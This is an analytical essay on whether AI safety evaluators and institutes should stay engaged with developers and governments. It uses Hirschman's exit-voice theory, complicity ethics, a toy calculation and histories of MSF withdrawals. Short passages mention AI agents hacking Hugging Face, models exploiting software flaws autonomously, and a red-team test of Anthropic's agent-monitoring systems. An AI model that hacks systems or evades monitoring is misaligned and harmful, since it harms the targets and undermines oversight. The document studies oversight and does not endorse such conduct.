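# Whether AI safety organisations should stay engaged in hostile or fragmented governance settings

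## What does it mean for an AI safety organisation to stay or to leave?

An AI safety organisation works mainly to reduce serious harm from artificial intelligence, from AI-assisted cyberattacks and engineered pathogens to the loss of human control over systems more capable than people. It can seldom do much about these harms alone, because companies build the models, governments write the laws, and any common rules between countries come from international talks. So it works with companies, governments and international bodies. Sometimes one of them turns hostile, splits into opposing camps, or changes its position after an election, and the organisation has to decide whether to keep working with it. The organisation may have several ties to the same company or government, and it can cut one while keeping the others.

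### The organisations and what they need

Research and campaign groups write studies and policy proposals, or try to move public opinion. Jess Whittlestone wrote *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* as an adviser at one of them, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Such groups need money and, above all, officials who will listen. They can publish without permission, but a paper that no official reads changes very little. In *Powerful states view AI governance as a tool*, an interview published by CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups, the researcher Federica Marconi points out that some international forums exclude such groups entirely, and that a seat in the others doesn't guarantee influence.

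An independent evaluator is an outside body that tests a developer's models, usually with access the developer grants. METR, a nonprofit, studies AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, but testing one before release, or examining how a company monitors its own agents, requires the company's consent and brings duties of secrecy. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are handling, and they refer to it by codename. The evaluator therefore learns things it cannot tell the public,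 which is awkward for METR because its stated mission is to discover and publish evidence.

A government institute does similar testing from inside the state. Britain's, now the AI Security Institute, was the first, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that keeps a database of AI policies, lists the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore as having followed its model. According to the AI Security Institute's *About* page, it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. Its position brings it money and the government's attention, but little or no legal authority. Its stated task is to inform governments, and its description of its work includes no power to stop a release.

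The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also relies on agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since promised to submit new models for review before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary testing scheme and expressly ruled out a compulsory one. It is uncertain how voluntary the scheme will be in practice. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that a developer who refused might face national security scrutiny and a damaged reputation. Still, an institute without legal authority keeps its access to models only as long as companies think it is worth giving.

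Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in a different position from the other organisations. A few, most prominently Anthropic, describe safety as one of their main purposes, though many people in the field dispute that description. These companies already have the models, but they need customers, investors and a government willing to let them trade. Other organisations also have to decide whether to keep working with them, so METR may be deciding whether to keep testing Anthropic's models while Anthropic is deciding whether to keep selling to the US government.

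Each of these bodies has a mandate, meaning the law, charter, contract or stated purpose that sets what it may and may not do. A mandate can make it hard for an organisation to leave. The AI Security Institute, for example, is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it can hardly boycott the department. A mandate can also rule out certain relationships, and METR's funding rules bar donations from employees of frontier developers. A campaign group that wrote its own purpose is much freer to leave, and usually has less access to lose.

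### Forms of engagement and withdrawal

Engagement is continued work with a counterpart. It comes in degrees, and from loosest to closest they run roughly as follows:

1. Public comment. The organisation publishes a critique or answers an official consultation. It needs nobody's consent.
2. Talks, in public or in private, with officials or company staff.
3. Membership of a forum. METR, for instance, belongs to a consortium on AI safety under NIST, the US standards agency.
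4. Advice. METR has a paid contract to help the European AI Office, which supervises the EU's rules for general-purpose models, with methods for assessing loss-of-control risks.
5. Testing on agreed terms. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.
6. Funding, in either direction. The AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 that it was paying for 60 projects on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as their makers intend. It is also one of METR's funders.
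7. Employment, where the organisation's people work inside the counterpart, or the counterpart hires them.

The order is loose, because a paid advisory contract may tie an organisation down more than a small grant would, and some arrangements fall between two rungs. For example, in early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. The tester came from an outside organisation, but the work was close to an employee's because it tested the company's internal security rather than a model. Closer ties generally let an organisation learn more but leave it less free to talk about what it has learned.

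Withdrawal means ending or suspending that work, in whole or in part. The mildest form is declining an invitation, grant or contract, which ends no existing work. Suspending work leaves a return open, ideally on conditions that both sides know. Resigning means that an individual leaves a job or a board seat. A boycott is a public refusal to take part, normally with a call for others to join. An organisation can also move its work elsewhere, for example to a state legislature, a foreign regulator or the general public when a national government has stopped listening.

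Most of these withdrawals can be quiet or public. A quiet exit preserves the relationship, but outsiders learn nothing from it. In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic publicly, writing on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists that resignation among the reasons Congress was under pressure to act, alongside calls for a slowdown from the heads of the leading developers. Because so many people were speaking out at once, nobody can say how much of the pressure came from one person's departure.

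METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies but still tests their models. Its funding rule seems to have become stricter over time. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, an undated and apparently older post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses those donations too. The separation is still incomplete, because developers let METR use their models for free, both for evaluations and for general research. Barnes listed this free access among METR's conflicting incentives.

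### Hostile, fragmented and fragile settings

A setting is hostile when the counterpart opposes the organisation's aims or punishes it for pursuing them. An obvious example is the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic over the company's limits on military use, which a US appeals court upheld in September 2026. However, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*, in The Straits Times, reports that judges in two courts disagreed on whether the motive was retaliation. The governments Whittlestone has in mind are indifferent rather than hostile. They have other priorities and don't respond to organisations that contact them, but they don't penalise them for trying.

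A setting is fragmented when several bodies or states share authority but do not agree on rules. International AI governance is an example, which Marconi describes as a patchwork of regulations and voluntary commitments with weak enforcement and no binding global framework. The EU has a comprehensive law, the AI Act. The United States treats technological dominance as a matter of national security, and China promotes its own governance initiative, which serves its strategic priorities. Even if nobody in such a setting is hostile to safety work, an agreement with one authority does not bind the others. Fragmentation also occurs within countries. The main frontier AI bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would all leave stronger state laws in force, so a developer could face federal and state rules at once.

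A fragile context is a country or region whose institutions cannot manage the risks it faces, often because of armed conflict. The idea comes from development aid. The OECD's *States of Fragility 2025* (2025) defines fragility as exposure to risk combined with too little resilience to manage, absorb or mitigate it. It scores 177 countries and territories on 56 economic, environmental, political, security, societal and human indicators. It finds high or extreme fragility in 61 of them, which hold a quarter of the world's population and 72% of its extremely poor people. In 2023, 27 of the 61 had organised violence, so war is common among them but not required for the rating. "Fragile context" is still a useful shorthand for the severe end of the scale, although the same edition dropped it as a general label, partly because many people found it insensitive and partly because every country is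 fragile to some degree.

These conditions can overlap. One ministry may be hostile while another is helpful, and a country at war may have two rival authorities that each claim to make the rules. The distinctions still matter because leaving has different effects in each condition. A hostile government may be glad to see a critic go. Where authority is fragmented, an organisation that leaves one forum can usually find another, though perhaps one with less power over the developers that matter. In a fragile context, there may be nobody to take over the work, and the people harmed by the organisation's departure probably had no say in what drove it out.

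### Political interest from 2023 to 2026

In late 2023 few safety organisations had to think hard about leaving, because governments were inviting them to take part. On 1 November, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) also mentions civil society experts among the participants, and Britain had announced its safety institute the week before. When the same series of summits reached Paris in February 2025, the title no longer included the word "safety". The US vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off",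 according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Sixty countries signed the closing document, Fox News reported, but the United States and Britain did not.

Whittlestone's advice for this period was to keep making the case, to look for policies that also genuinely serve a government's other goals, and to have proposals ready in case an incident revived interest. Incidents followed in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, which led an administration that had resisted oversight to issue the June testing order. That summer, OpenAI's agents hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Trump replied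 that the idea of AI destroying the world was a "hoax", but by then Congress was moving towards oversight. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills under consideration in early December, each of which would let the government block dangerous models, and cites a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown.

So public concern and legislative interest had returned while relations between the US government and at least one leading developer had partly broken down. Four days after the appeals court ruled against his company, Amodei went to the White House and signed a voluntary accord with Trump and the heads of other technology firms, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The signatories promised internal controls, a team to check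 them, an independent external auditor and a board committee to receive the reports. The accord has no penalties for breaking these promises, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it doesn't specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the month. An independent evaluator that receives an offer therefore has a few weeks to decide whether to accept access before the terms are settled or leave the role to whoever else will take it.

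## What are the arguments for staying and for leaving?

### Exit and voice

The best-known theory of this choice is about customers and members. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when a firm, association or government they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. When enough customers leave, sales fall and managers have to work out why. Voice works through argument, embarrassment and organised pressure. It takes more effort than exit and works only if somebody in charge listens.

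The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because managers have more reason to listen to a complaint from someone who might leave. It can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality, and would have complained most effectively, tend to leave first. Hirschman's original example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The customers who might have forced an improvement moved their goods by road instead, and the railway could survive without them because the state covered its losses. Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, is the attachment that keeps such people long enough for them to complain.

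Hirschman also saw that some exits are incomplete. Someone who leaves a body whose decisions affect everybody still has to live with those decisions, unlike a driver who switches to another make of car. An evaluator that stops working with a developer remains exposed to whatever the developer releases. This can trap people, because the worse things get, the more they feel they must stay to prevent something worse. Hirschman had in mind the officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the US government. Their colleagues came to expect their objections, heard them out and then discounted them.

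In a later essay, also titled *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman decided that he had underrated voice. He had assumed that exit generally involved no sacrifice unless loyalty was present, and that voice was burdensome. But an evaluator that exits gives up access it may have spent years negotiating. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, an essay on Hirschman's theory, points out that a firm may not learn from a departure what was wrong, whereas voice gives it detailed information and denies it an easy way to get rid of its most demanding customers.

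In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) built a model in which people are more likely to complain, or use "voice", in concentrated markets. They tested it on tweets to major US airlines and found that people tweeted at the airlines more when quality fell. Frontier AI is also a concentrated market, so one might expect plenty of voice there too, but the number of complaints doesn't show whether they worked.

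An evaluator's financial relationship with a developer differs from a customer's. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face hack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, so OpenAI would lose no revenue if METR left. It would lose expert help and the ability to say that outsiders had investigated. An evaluator's leverage, meaning its ability to change the developer's conduct, depends on how much the developer needs those things and whether it believes the evaluator's threat to leave. The signatories of the White House accord now need external auditors, which gives evaluators as a group some leverage. A single evaluator has much less if the developer can choose another.

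### The case for staying

Staying gives an organisation information that it can't get from outside, and sometimes a chance to change what happens. One example is the Hugging Face investigation, which METR worked on with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the researchers planned two days at OpenAI but spent six there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Their report contained figures that neither company had published. If they had left in protest after the first visit, their complaint would have been fair, but their report would have been much poorer.

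Even so, the developer controls much of what an insider can learn and pass on. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from that report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said nothing else important to their conclusions was lost. An organisation may also learn less from its access than it hopes. Alex Mallen of Redwood said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings tested. So even an evaluator with excellent access can have only a small chance of preventing a disaster.

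Another reason to stay is that other people may depend on the work. If an aid agency leaves a war zone, its patients lose their treatment, even if the agency left for good reasons. Similarly, the people a dangerous model might harm have no part in a dispute between an evaluator and a developer. This argument is weaker for AI than for medicine, because an aid agency can count its patients and ask them what they want, while an evaluator is trying to protect almost everybody and can't tell whom it has saved. Some humanitarian writers argue that serious, immediate suffering should count for more than speculative political gains, which usually favours staying. But when an evaluator's main worry is a future loss of control, the benefits of staying are also speculative.

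Probably the most common argument for staying is that somebody worse would take the job. Its strength depends on replaceability, which is how likely someone else is to fill the place and how well they would do it. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access like an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the lab they assess. If every nonprofit refused Anthropic's terms, firms with such ties could easily fill the remaining places too.

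By contrast, OpenAI signed agreements with four specialist AI research groups on 16 November 2026: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. If one had refused, OpenAI could probably have found a competent substitute, perhaps among the other three. In that case, an evaluator would do little damage by leaving, but would also add little by staying.

The argument that "someone worse would do it" is also an excuse anybody can use, including a worse evaluator. Evaluators can weaken it by acting together. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter setting minimum conditions for this work, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. If most qualified evaluators insist on those conditions, a developer that rejects them will have trouble finding a good replacement. It can still hire from outside the group, and a general consultancy may satisfy the developer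 even if its work isn't good enough for the public.

### The case for leaving

The main worry about staying is legitimation, meaning that an organisation's presence lends credibility to those it engages with. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public gets to read. They warn that if evaluation on company terms becomes normal, it will reinforce a narrow idea of what independent evaluation is for. In that case, one evaluator's compromise will make it harder for others to ask for better terms.

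OpenAI's November agreements with four groups of evaluators show how this might happen. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as an employee. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), objects that the agreements provide only for short pilots, with no access to internal Slack messages and limits on which staff the evaluators can talk to. None of the groups is checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI can now name four credible partners while giving them less than it promised. Mowshowitz still welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, and he thinks critics should acknowledge this while also pointing out the shortcomings.

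The credibility an evaluator lends a developer depends partly on what the evaluator may publish. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, and it will list the questions it couldn't assess. A developer would find it hard to present such a report as a general endorsement. Transluce is in a weaker position because it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

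Aid workers have a different answer to the charge that engagement confers legitimacy. Fiona Terry, a researcher at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told The Global Observatory that she once wanted Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical aid organisation, to drop neutrality from its charter because it seemed to treat killers and victims alike. She now considers neutrality a tool for reaching people rather than a moral position. During the Rwandan genocide, a colleague of hers drank beer with militiamen at roadblocks so that they would let him take Tutsis to hospital. This defence only partly applies to AI, because an evaluator produces a judgement about the developer that the developer can quote, whereas the Red Cross wasn't there to certify the militia.

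Another reason to leave is that dependence on developers makes people careful about what they say. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that assessors who need a developer's cooperation to see future models may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that would endanger that cooperation. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the paper on verification organisations, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost". The best evidence comes from METR and Redwood, which said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report. OpenAI hadn't paid METR for the assessment, so refusing a developer's money evidently doesn't remove this pressure.

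An evaluator that leaves can criticise more freely, but it soon has nothing new to report, and its earlier promises of secrecy may still bind it. Reuters saw one contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Legal protection might help more than leaving would. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes calls for a "safe harbour", which would protect researchers who probe models from losing their access or facing legal threats.

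Exit can also send a signal to outsiders. Giving up something valuable makes an organisation's criticism more convincing than a press release would. But outsiders may think the organisation lost its funding or finished the job, so it has to explain why it left. That explanation is itself a use of voice, and secrecy rules may keep it from sharing the most persuasive details. A threat to leave can work several times if the organisation never has to carry it out, but leaving uses up most of its leverage. And if the strictest evaluators leave, the developer is left with the more accommodating ones, much as the Nigerian railway was left with its least demanding customers.

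### Degrees of complicity

Some people would leave even if staying did more good, because they don't want to be complicit. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Chiara Lepora, an MSF doctor, and the philosopher Robert Goodin tried to define complicity more precisely. Hugo Slim's 2013 review recounts the incident that prompted the book. A young soldier in a poor, war-torn country asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape, and she said yes. Afterwards she wondered whether her answer had made her complicit in any rape he went on to commit.

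Lepora and Goodin's 2017 précis of *On complicity and compromise* defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. This excludes two kinds of involvement that people often call complicity. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is a principal and bears full responsibility. People whose involvement has no causal effect, such as someone who pardons a wrong that is wholly in the past, are not complicit, though they may still deserve blame for something else.

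Between these limits complicity comes in degrees. In Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for contributing, how much they contribute and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the relationship as a formula:

blameworthiness = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

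A contributor is responsible, and so can be blamed, only if they acted voluntarily and knew, or could and should have known, that they were contributing and that the act was wrong. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but isn't to blame for it. The size of the contribution depends on factors such as how essential it was, how close it was to the wrong and whether anyone could reverse it.

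Suppose a developer recklessly releases a dangerous model and cites an evaluator's tests in its defence. The evaluator doesn't share the developer's purpose, so the second part of the formula is zero. It worked voluntarily, and it could probably have foreseen how the developer would use its name. The badness of the release may be enormous. The evaluator's blame then depends mostly on its contribution, which is large if the developer needed the tests to release the model and small if the developer would have released it anyway.

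The formula gives only *pro tanto* blame, which other considerations can outweigh. Lepora and Goodin's example is Oskar Schindler, who consorted with Nazis and contributed to the German war effort while protecting about 1,200 Jews from the Holocaust. They think he was complicit and was right to be, given what he was doing for the people he protected. They set the threshold for complicity low so that people will notice they have "a case to answer" before they are too involved to turn back.

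Slim expects some readers to find this too liberal, or too concerned with consequences. The philosopher Christopher Kutz takes a stricter view. Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains that Kutz holds people responsible for taking part, in addition to any responsibility they have for directly causing harm. On this view, an evaluator whose tests made no difference to a reckless release might still be responsible for having taken part. Lepora and Goodin would first look for at least a potential causal contribution.

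### Moral narcissism

A group writing in the Journal of Medical Ethics, including members of MSF, accepts that complicity is real but doubts that it helps anyone decide whether to stay. The group thinks that contributing to a wrong doesn't by itself oblige an agency to withdraw, though people often assume it does. If an agency sends supplies to a refugee camp and a warlord unexpectedly steals them, the agency has helped his war effort, but it isn't responsible for an outcome it couldn't reasonably have foreseen. If it sends more supplies after the theft, it bears some responsibility for taking the risk, though not for the war itself. It still has to decide whether the good the supplies do justifies that risk.

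The group criticises Lepora and Goodin for sometimes assigning responsibility for effects that nobody could have foreseen. This criticism seems unfair, because under their formula a contributor who couldn't have known has no responsibility and therefore no blame. The objection to treating complicity as decisive is stronger, and Lepora and Goodin agree with it.

The group calls the danger moral narcissism, which means caring more about being seen as a good person or organisation than about how one's actions affect others. An agency that fears contamination may withdraw from a place where it would have done far more good than harm. The idea draws partly on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that people can't be expected to drop their deepest commitments whenever doing so would increase total welfare. Williams also recognised that integrity can become self-indulgence when someone's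 concern shifts from other people to their own self-image.

However, an evaluator that cares about its image isn't always being narcissistic. Its findings are useful only if people believe them, so a damaged reputation can reduce the good it does later. One rough test is whether it would still want to leave if nobody would ever hear about the decision. If not, it should be able to name some practical use for the publicity, such as warning the public or strengthening other evaluators' demands. Vanity can also favour staying. Being one of the few outsiders allowed inside a leading AI company is flattering, and an organisation can easily mistake the pleasure of access for influence.

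### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how these arguments trade off against one another. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose an evaluator could prevent a harm worth B = 100. Let p be its chance of preventing the harm if it stays, r the chance that an equally good replacement would do so, L the cost of the legitimation it lends, and q the chance that its exit prevents the harm. Then:

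value of staying = p × B × (1 − r) − L

value of leaving = q × B

With p = 0.10, r = 0.3 and L = 2, staying is worth 0.10 × 100 × 0.7 − 2 = 5. With q = 0.03, leaving is worth 3, so the evaluator should stay. If L rises to 5, staying is worth only 2 and leaving is better.

The table shows how much each quantity would have to change to make the two options equally good, with the others fixed at their original values.

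| Quantity | Original value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of preventing the harm by staying | 0.10 | about 0.07 |
| r, chance that a replacement would do so | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| L, cost of legitimation | 2 | 4 |
| q, chance that exit prevents the harm | 0.03 | 0.05 |

These are small changes. Nobody can estimate their chance of preventing a catastrophe to within three percentage points, so two sensible people could easily reach opposite answers.

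Higher stakes don't necessarily settle whether to stay either. If B rises to 1,000 and L stays at 2, staying is worth 68 and leaving 30. But L would probably rise too, because lending credibility to a more dangerous project does more damage. If L is always 2% of B, the size of the harm has no effect on which option is better.

The formula also slightly understates the case for staying, because it counts the work a replacement might do but not the credibility the replacement might lend the developer. If a replacement lent the same credibility, leaving wouldn't avoid all of L. Suppose L = 5 and there is a 30% chance that a replacement would supply that credibility. The evaluator's own presence then adds an expected loss of only 3.5, so staying is worth 3.5 and again narrowly beats leaving.

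The hardest quantities to estimate are probably q and L. Exits are rare and tend to happen when many other people are also complaining, so it is difficult to tell what any one exit achieved. Legitimation does damage slowly, through laws that legislators don't pass or questions that journalists don't ask, and there is no obvious way to measure this damage in the same units as a prevented disaster. An evaluator can learn something about p from how often developers have fixed the problems it found, though fixing a problem doesn't necessarily avert a catastrophe. The quantity it can estimate best is r, by looking at who else has the skills and would accept the terms.

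The calculation leaves out partial withdrawal, which may be better than either staying or leaving. It also doesn't account for the risk that an evaluator who leaves may not be able to return, whereas one who stays can usually leave later. That is a reason to hesitate before leaving when the estimates are close. Finally, the calculation is for an evaluator acting alone, but five evaluators leaving together might achieve much more than five times what one could.

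The calculation leaves out duties that don't depend on results. An evaluator may have promised to keep a secret or to finish a job. It may believe it owes the public the truth even when silence would preserve useful access, or that it must not take part in a reckless project whatever good it could do there. Some duties favour staying, such as an aid agency's duty to patients who have relied on it for years. An organisation that accepts such duties can still use the calculation, but only to choose among the options its duties allow.

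## What happened when aid organisations stayed or left?

Aid agencies have been deciding for decades whether to leave wars and dictatorships, so their record gives some idea of what leaving achieves and whom it harms. MSF's departures are the easiest to study because MSF announced them publicly and later published histories of its internal arguments. It is a federation of national sections (French, Belgian, Dutch and others), which have sometimes disagreed and acted separately.

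### The Rwandan refugee camps

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists killed between 800,000 and a million Rwandan Tutsi. A rebel army founded by Tutsi exiles then took power, and many of the people responsible for the genocide fled abroad, taking hundreds of thousands of other Rwandans with them. MSF went to the refugee camps in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, to fight cholera. *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (Binet, 2026) reports that once the epidemic was under control, MSF staff found that organisers of the genocide ran the camps. These organisers diverted aid on a massive scale, threatened refugees who wanted to go home, and planned to reconquer Rwanda.

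Staff from every section were revolted, but they disagreed about what to do. The French section argued that a humanitarian organisation has no mandate except the one it gives itself, and refused to strengthen the killers. The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections thought the refugees still needed help and that nobody had yet tried everything to break the leaders' control.

MSF's *Chronology of Events 1994-1995* (2025) shows how badly the sections coordinated. On 14 October an MSF evaluation team and the field coordinators agreed to keep lobbying governments and to reassess in six weeks. Two weeks later the French section's board voted to leave all the camps within a month. On 2 November, 13 aid groups, including the French, Belgian and Dutch sections, threatened to withdraw unless security improved. On 24 November the Belgian and Dutch sections decided to stay. Six days later, after the joint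 threat had collapsed, the UN Security Council indefinitely postponed a proposal to send an international force to the camps.

MSF's French section left its last camps in Zaire in November and those in Tanzania at the end of December. By then the medical emergency was over. In The Moscow Times' *Charity Quits Camps*, Fiona Terry, who was running the French programme in Tanzania, put malnutrition at 2 to 4% among the refugees and about 7% among local Tanzanians. The Dutch section was willing to take over the French programmes in Tanzania, which was good for the patients but meant that the camp leaders would lose very little. Although the French section had campaigned to explain its reasons to the press and donors, a spokesman for the UN refugee agency accused MSF of going home for Christmas.

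Of the sections that stayed, the Belgian one worked to loosen the leaders' hold on aid, and the Dutch one published two reports to press governments to act. Both boards voted in August 1995 to leave, and their teams left the main camps that December, a year after the French section. The camps lasted until late 1996, when forces backed by Rwanda's new government attacked them.

This is probably the closest anyone will get to a controlled comparison, because parts of one organisation made opposite choices in the same place. Neither staying nor leaving broke the leaders' control. Staying gave patients another year of care, but it also allowed the theft of an unknown amount of aid. It is unclear what would have happened if all 13 groups had left together.

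### North Korea

North Korea asked for international aid for the first time in August 1995, after floods destroyed its harvest. MSF worked there briefly that year and returned in 1997. When it left in 1998, it was the largest medical organisation in the country. According to its statement at the time (MSF, 1998), it was supporting about 1,400 health centres and hospitals in provinces with seven million people. In ten months it had also worked in 64 feeding centres, which cared for around 14,000 children.

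MSF had little idea whom its aid in North Korea was helping. Binet (2026), in *MSF and North Korea 1995-1998*, records that MSF's 13 international staff worked under tight surveillance and couldn't assess needs or check where supplies went. MSF asked from 1996 onwards to carry out a proper nutritional survey, but the government never gave permission. In April and August 1998, a French team went to the Chinese side of the border to interview refugees instead. The refugees described a large famine and said that aid went first to the army and to people the regime considered useful and loyal, which MSF could not have learned by staying inside the country.

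That August, MSF's agreement with the government came up for renewal. The government offered only to let MSF import raw materials for the national pharmaceutical industry. MSF refused because this was not a medical aid organisation's job, and its last team left on 1 October. It also called on other countries to stop sending aid until they could check that it reached the most vulnerable people. They kept sending it, and in 2001 the United States was still supplying about 40% of the country's food aid.

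Most agencies stayed, which makes some comparison possible. Smith (2002), in *Overcoming Humanitarian Dilemmas in the DPRK (North Korea)*, points out that the departures were well publicised but few. Five resident non-governmental groups left and six arrived. Many of those that stayed reported slow improvement. By October 2001 the UN's World Food Programme could work in 163 of 206 counties, and its staff made about 400 visits a month. They still had to give a week's notice, and officials sometimes cancelled visits without a good explanation. Shortly after MSF left, the remaining agencies issued joint principles, one of which was to distribute aid only where they had access.

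When Oxfam left in December 1999, it had been negotiating with the government over how to monitor water quality. Its country director told Smith that the government had agreed to almost everything by then. This came too late to change Oxfam's decision. An organisation that has decided to leave should probably check again, just before it goes, whether its reason still holds.

The evidence on both sides is weak. The reports of improvement come mostly from agencies that stayed, which wanted to believe that staying was worthwhile. Access to more counties also doesn't prove that food reached the hungriest people, and MSF's refugee interviews suggested that in one of the worst-off provinces it did not. MSF told Smith that it found it hard to judge whether conditions had changed, because it hadn't worked in the country for more than three years. It also couldn't easily return. A Dutch delegation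 visited in 2004 to prepare a new mission, but no mission followed.

### Afghanistan and Somalia

MSF left these two countries mainly because people were killing its staff. In June 2004, gunmen ambushed a clearly marked MSF car in the Afghan province of Badghis and murdered five people. MSF was then working in 13 provinces with about 1,400 Afghan and 80 international staff. It gave two main reasons for leaving in its *Transcript of Press Conference held in Kabul, Afghanistan on July 28, 2004* (2004). The government had failed to arrest the suspects it said it had identified, and an alleged Taliban spokesman had threatened more attacks. MSF also complained that the US-led coalition was using aid to win support for the war. In one leaflet, the coalition told Afghans to pass on information about the Taliban if they wanted aid to continue. But MSF said this had been going on for years and wouldn't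 have made it leave by itself.

MSF's book about negotiating access, *Humanitarian Negotiations Revealed*, is more critical of the organisation. MSF had been handing over clinics since 2003 and had made no real attempt to restore contact with the Taliban after they lost power in 2001. Many people inside MSF saw the murders as the tragic end of a retreat already under way.

The Red Cross had also lost a delegate in Afghanistan, murdered on a Taliban commander's orders in 2003, but it stayed. It used its visits to prisoners and its work with amputees to rebuild contact with the Taliban leadership. By August 2007 the Taliban trusted it enough to let it mediate talks about a group of South Korean hostages. The Red Cross later shared its contacts and advice with MSF, which made MSF's return much easier.

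MSF went back in June 2009, when it signed agreements to support two public hospitals, one in Kabul and the other in Helmand, where the fighting was heaviest. Under the agreements, MSF kept control of its drugs and medical work, the hospitals banned weapons, and security forces could not arrest patients during treatment. MSF also got an exemption from a rule that made other medical groups subcontractors of the health ministry.

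MSF's absence probably did not win these terms. MSF's *Afghanistan* (2009) explains the return by the worsening situation of Afghans, and mentions no arrests or retracted threats. MSF's Michiel Hofman told Daily Maverick (2012) that by the time MSF returned, the armed opposition held over 40% of the country and needed to provide services, while the new Obama administration put more emphasis on the traditional rules of war. The health minister also wanted to improve his image before an election. MSF had to find new contacts, and it lost months because the first Taliban representatives it spoke to had no authority in Helmand.

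In Somalia, MSF had tolerated much more before it left. Attackers killed 16 of its staff there between 1991 and August 2013, and it was using armed guards, which it did in no other country. MSF (2013) announced that it was closing all its programmes there after 22 years, saying that some of the people it had to negotiate with for safety had taken part in or approved of the attacks. In 2012, its teams provided more than 624,000 consultations, treated 30,090 malnourished children and delivered 7,300 babies.

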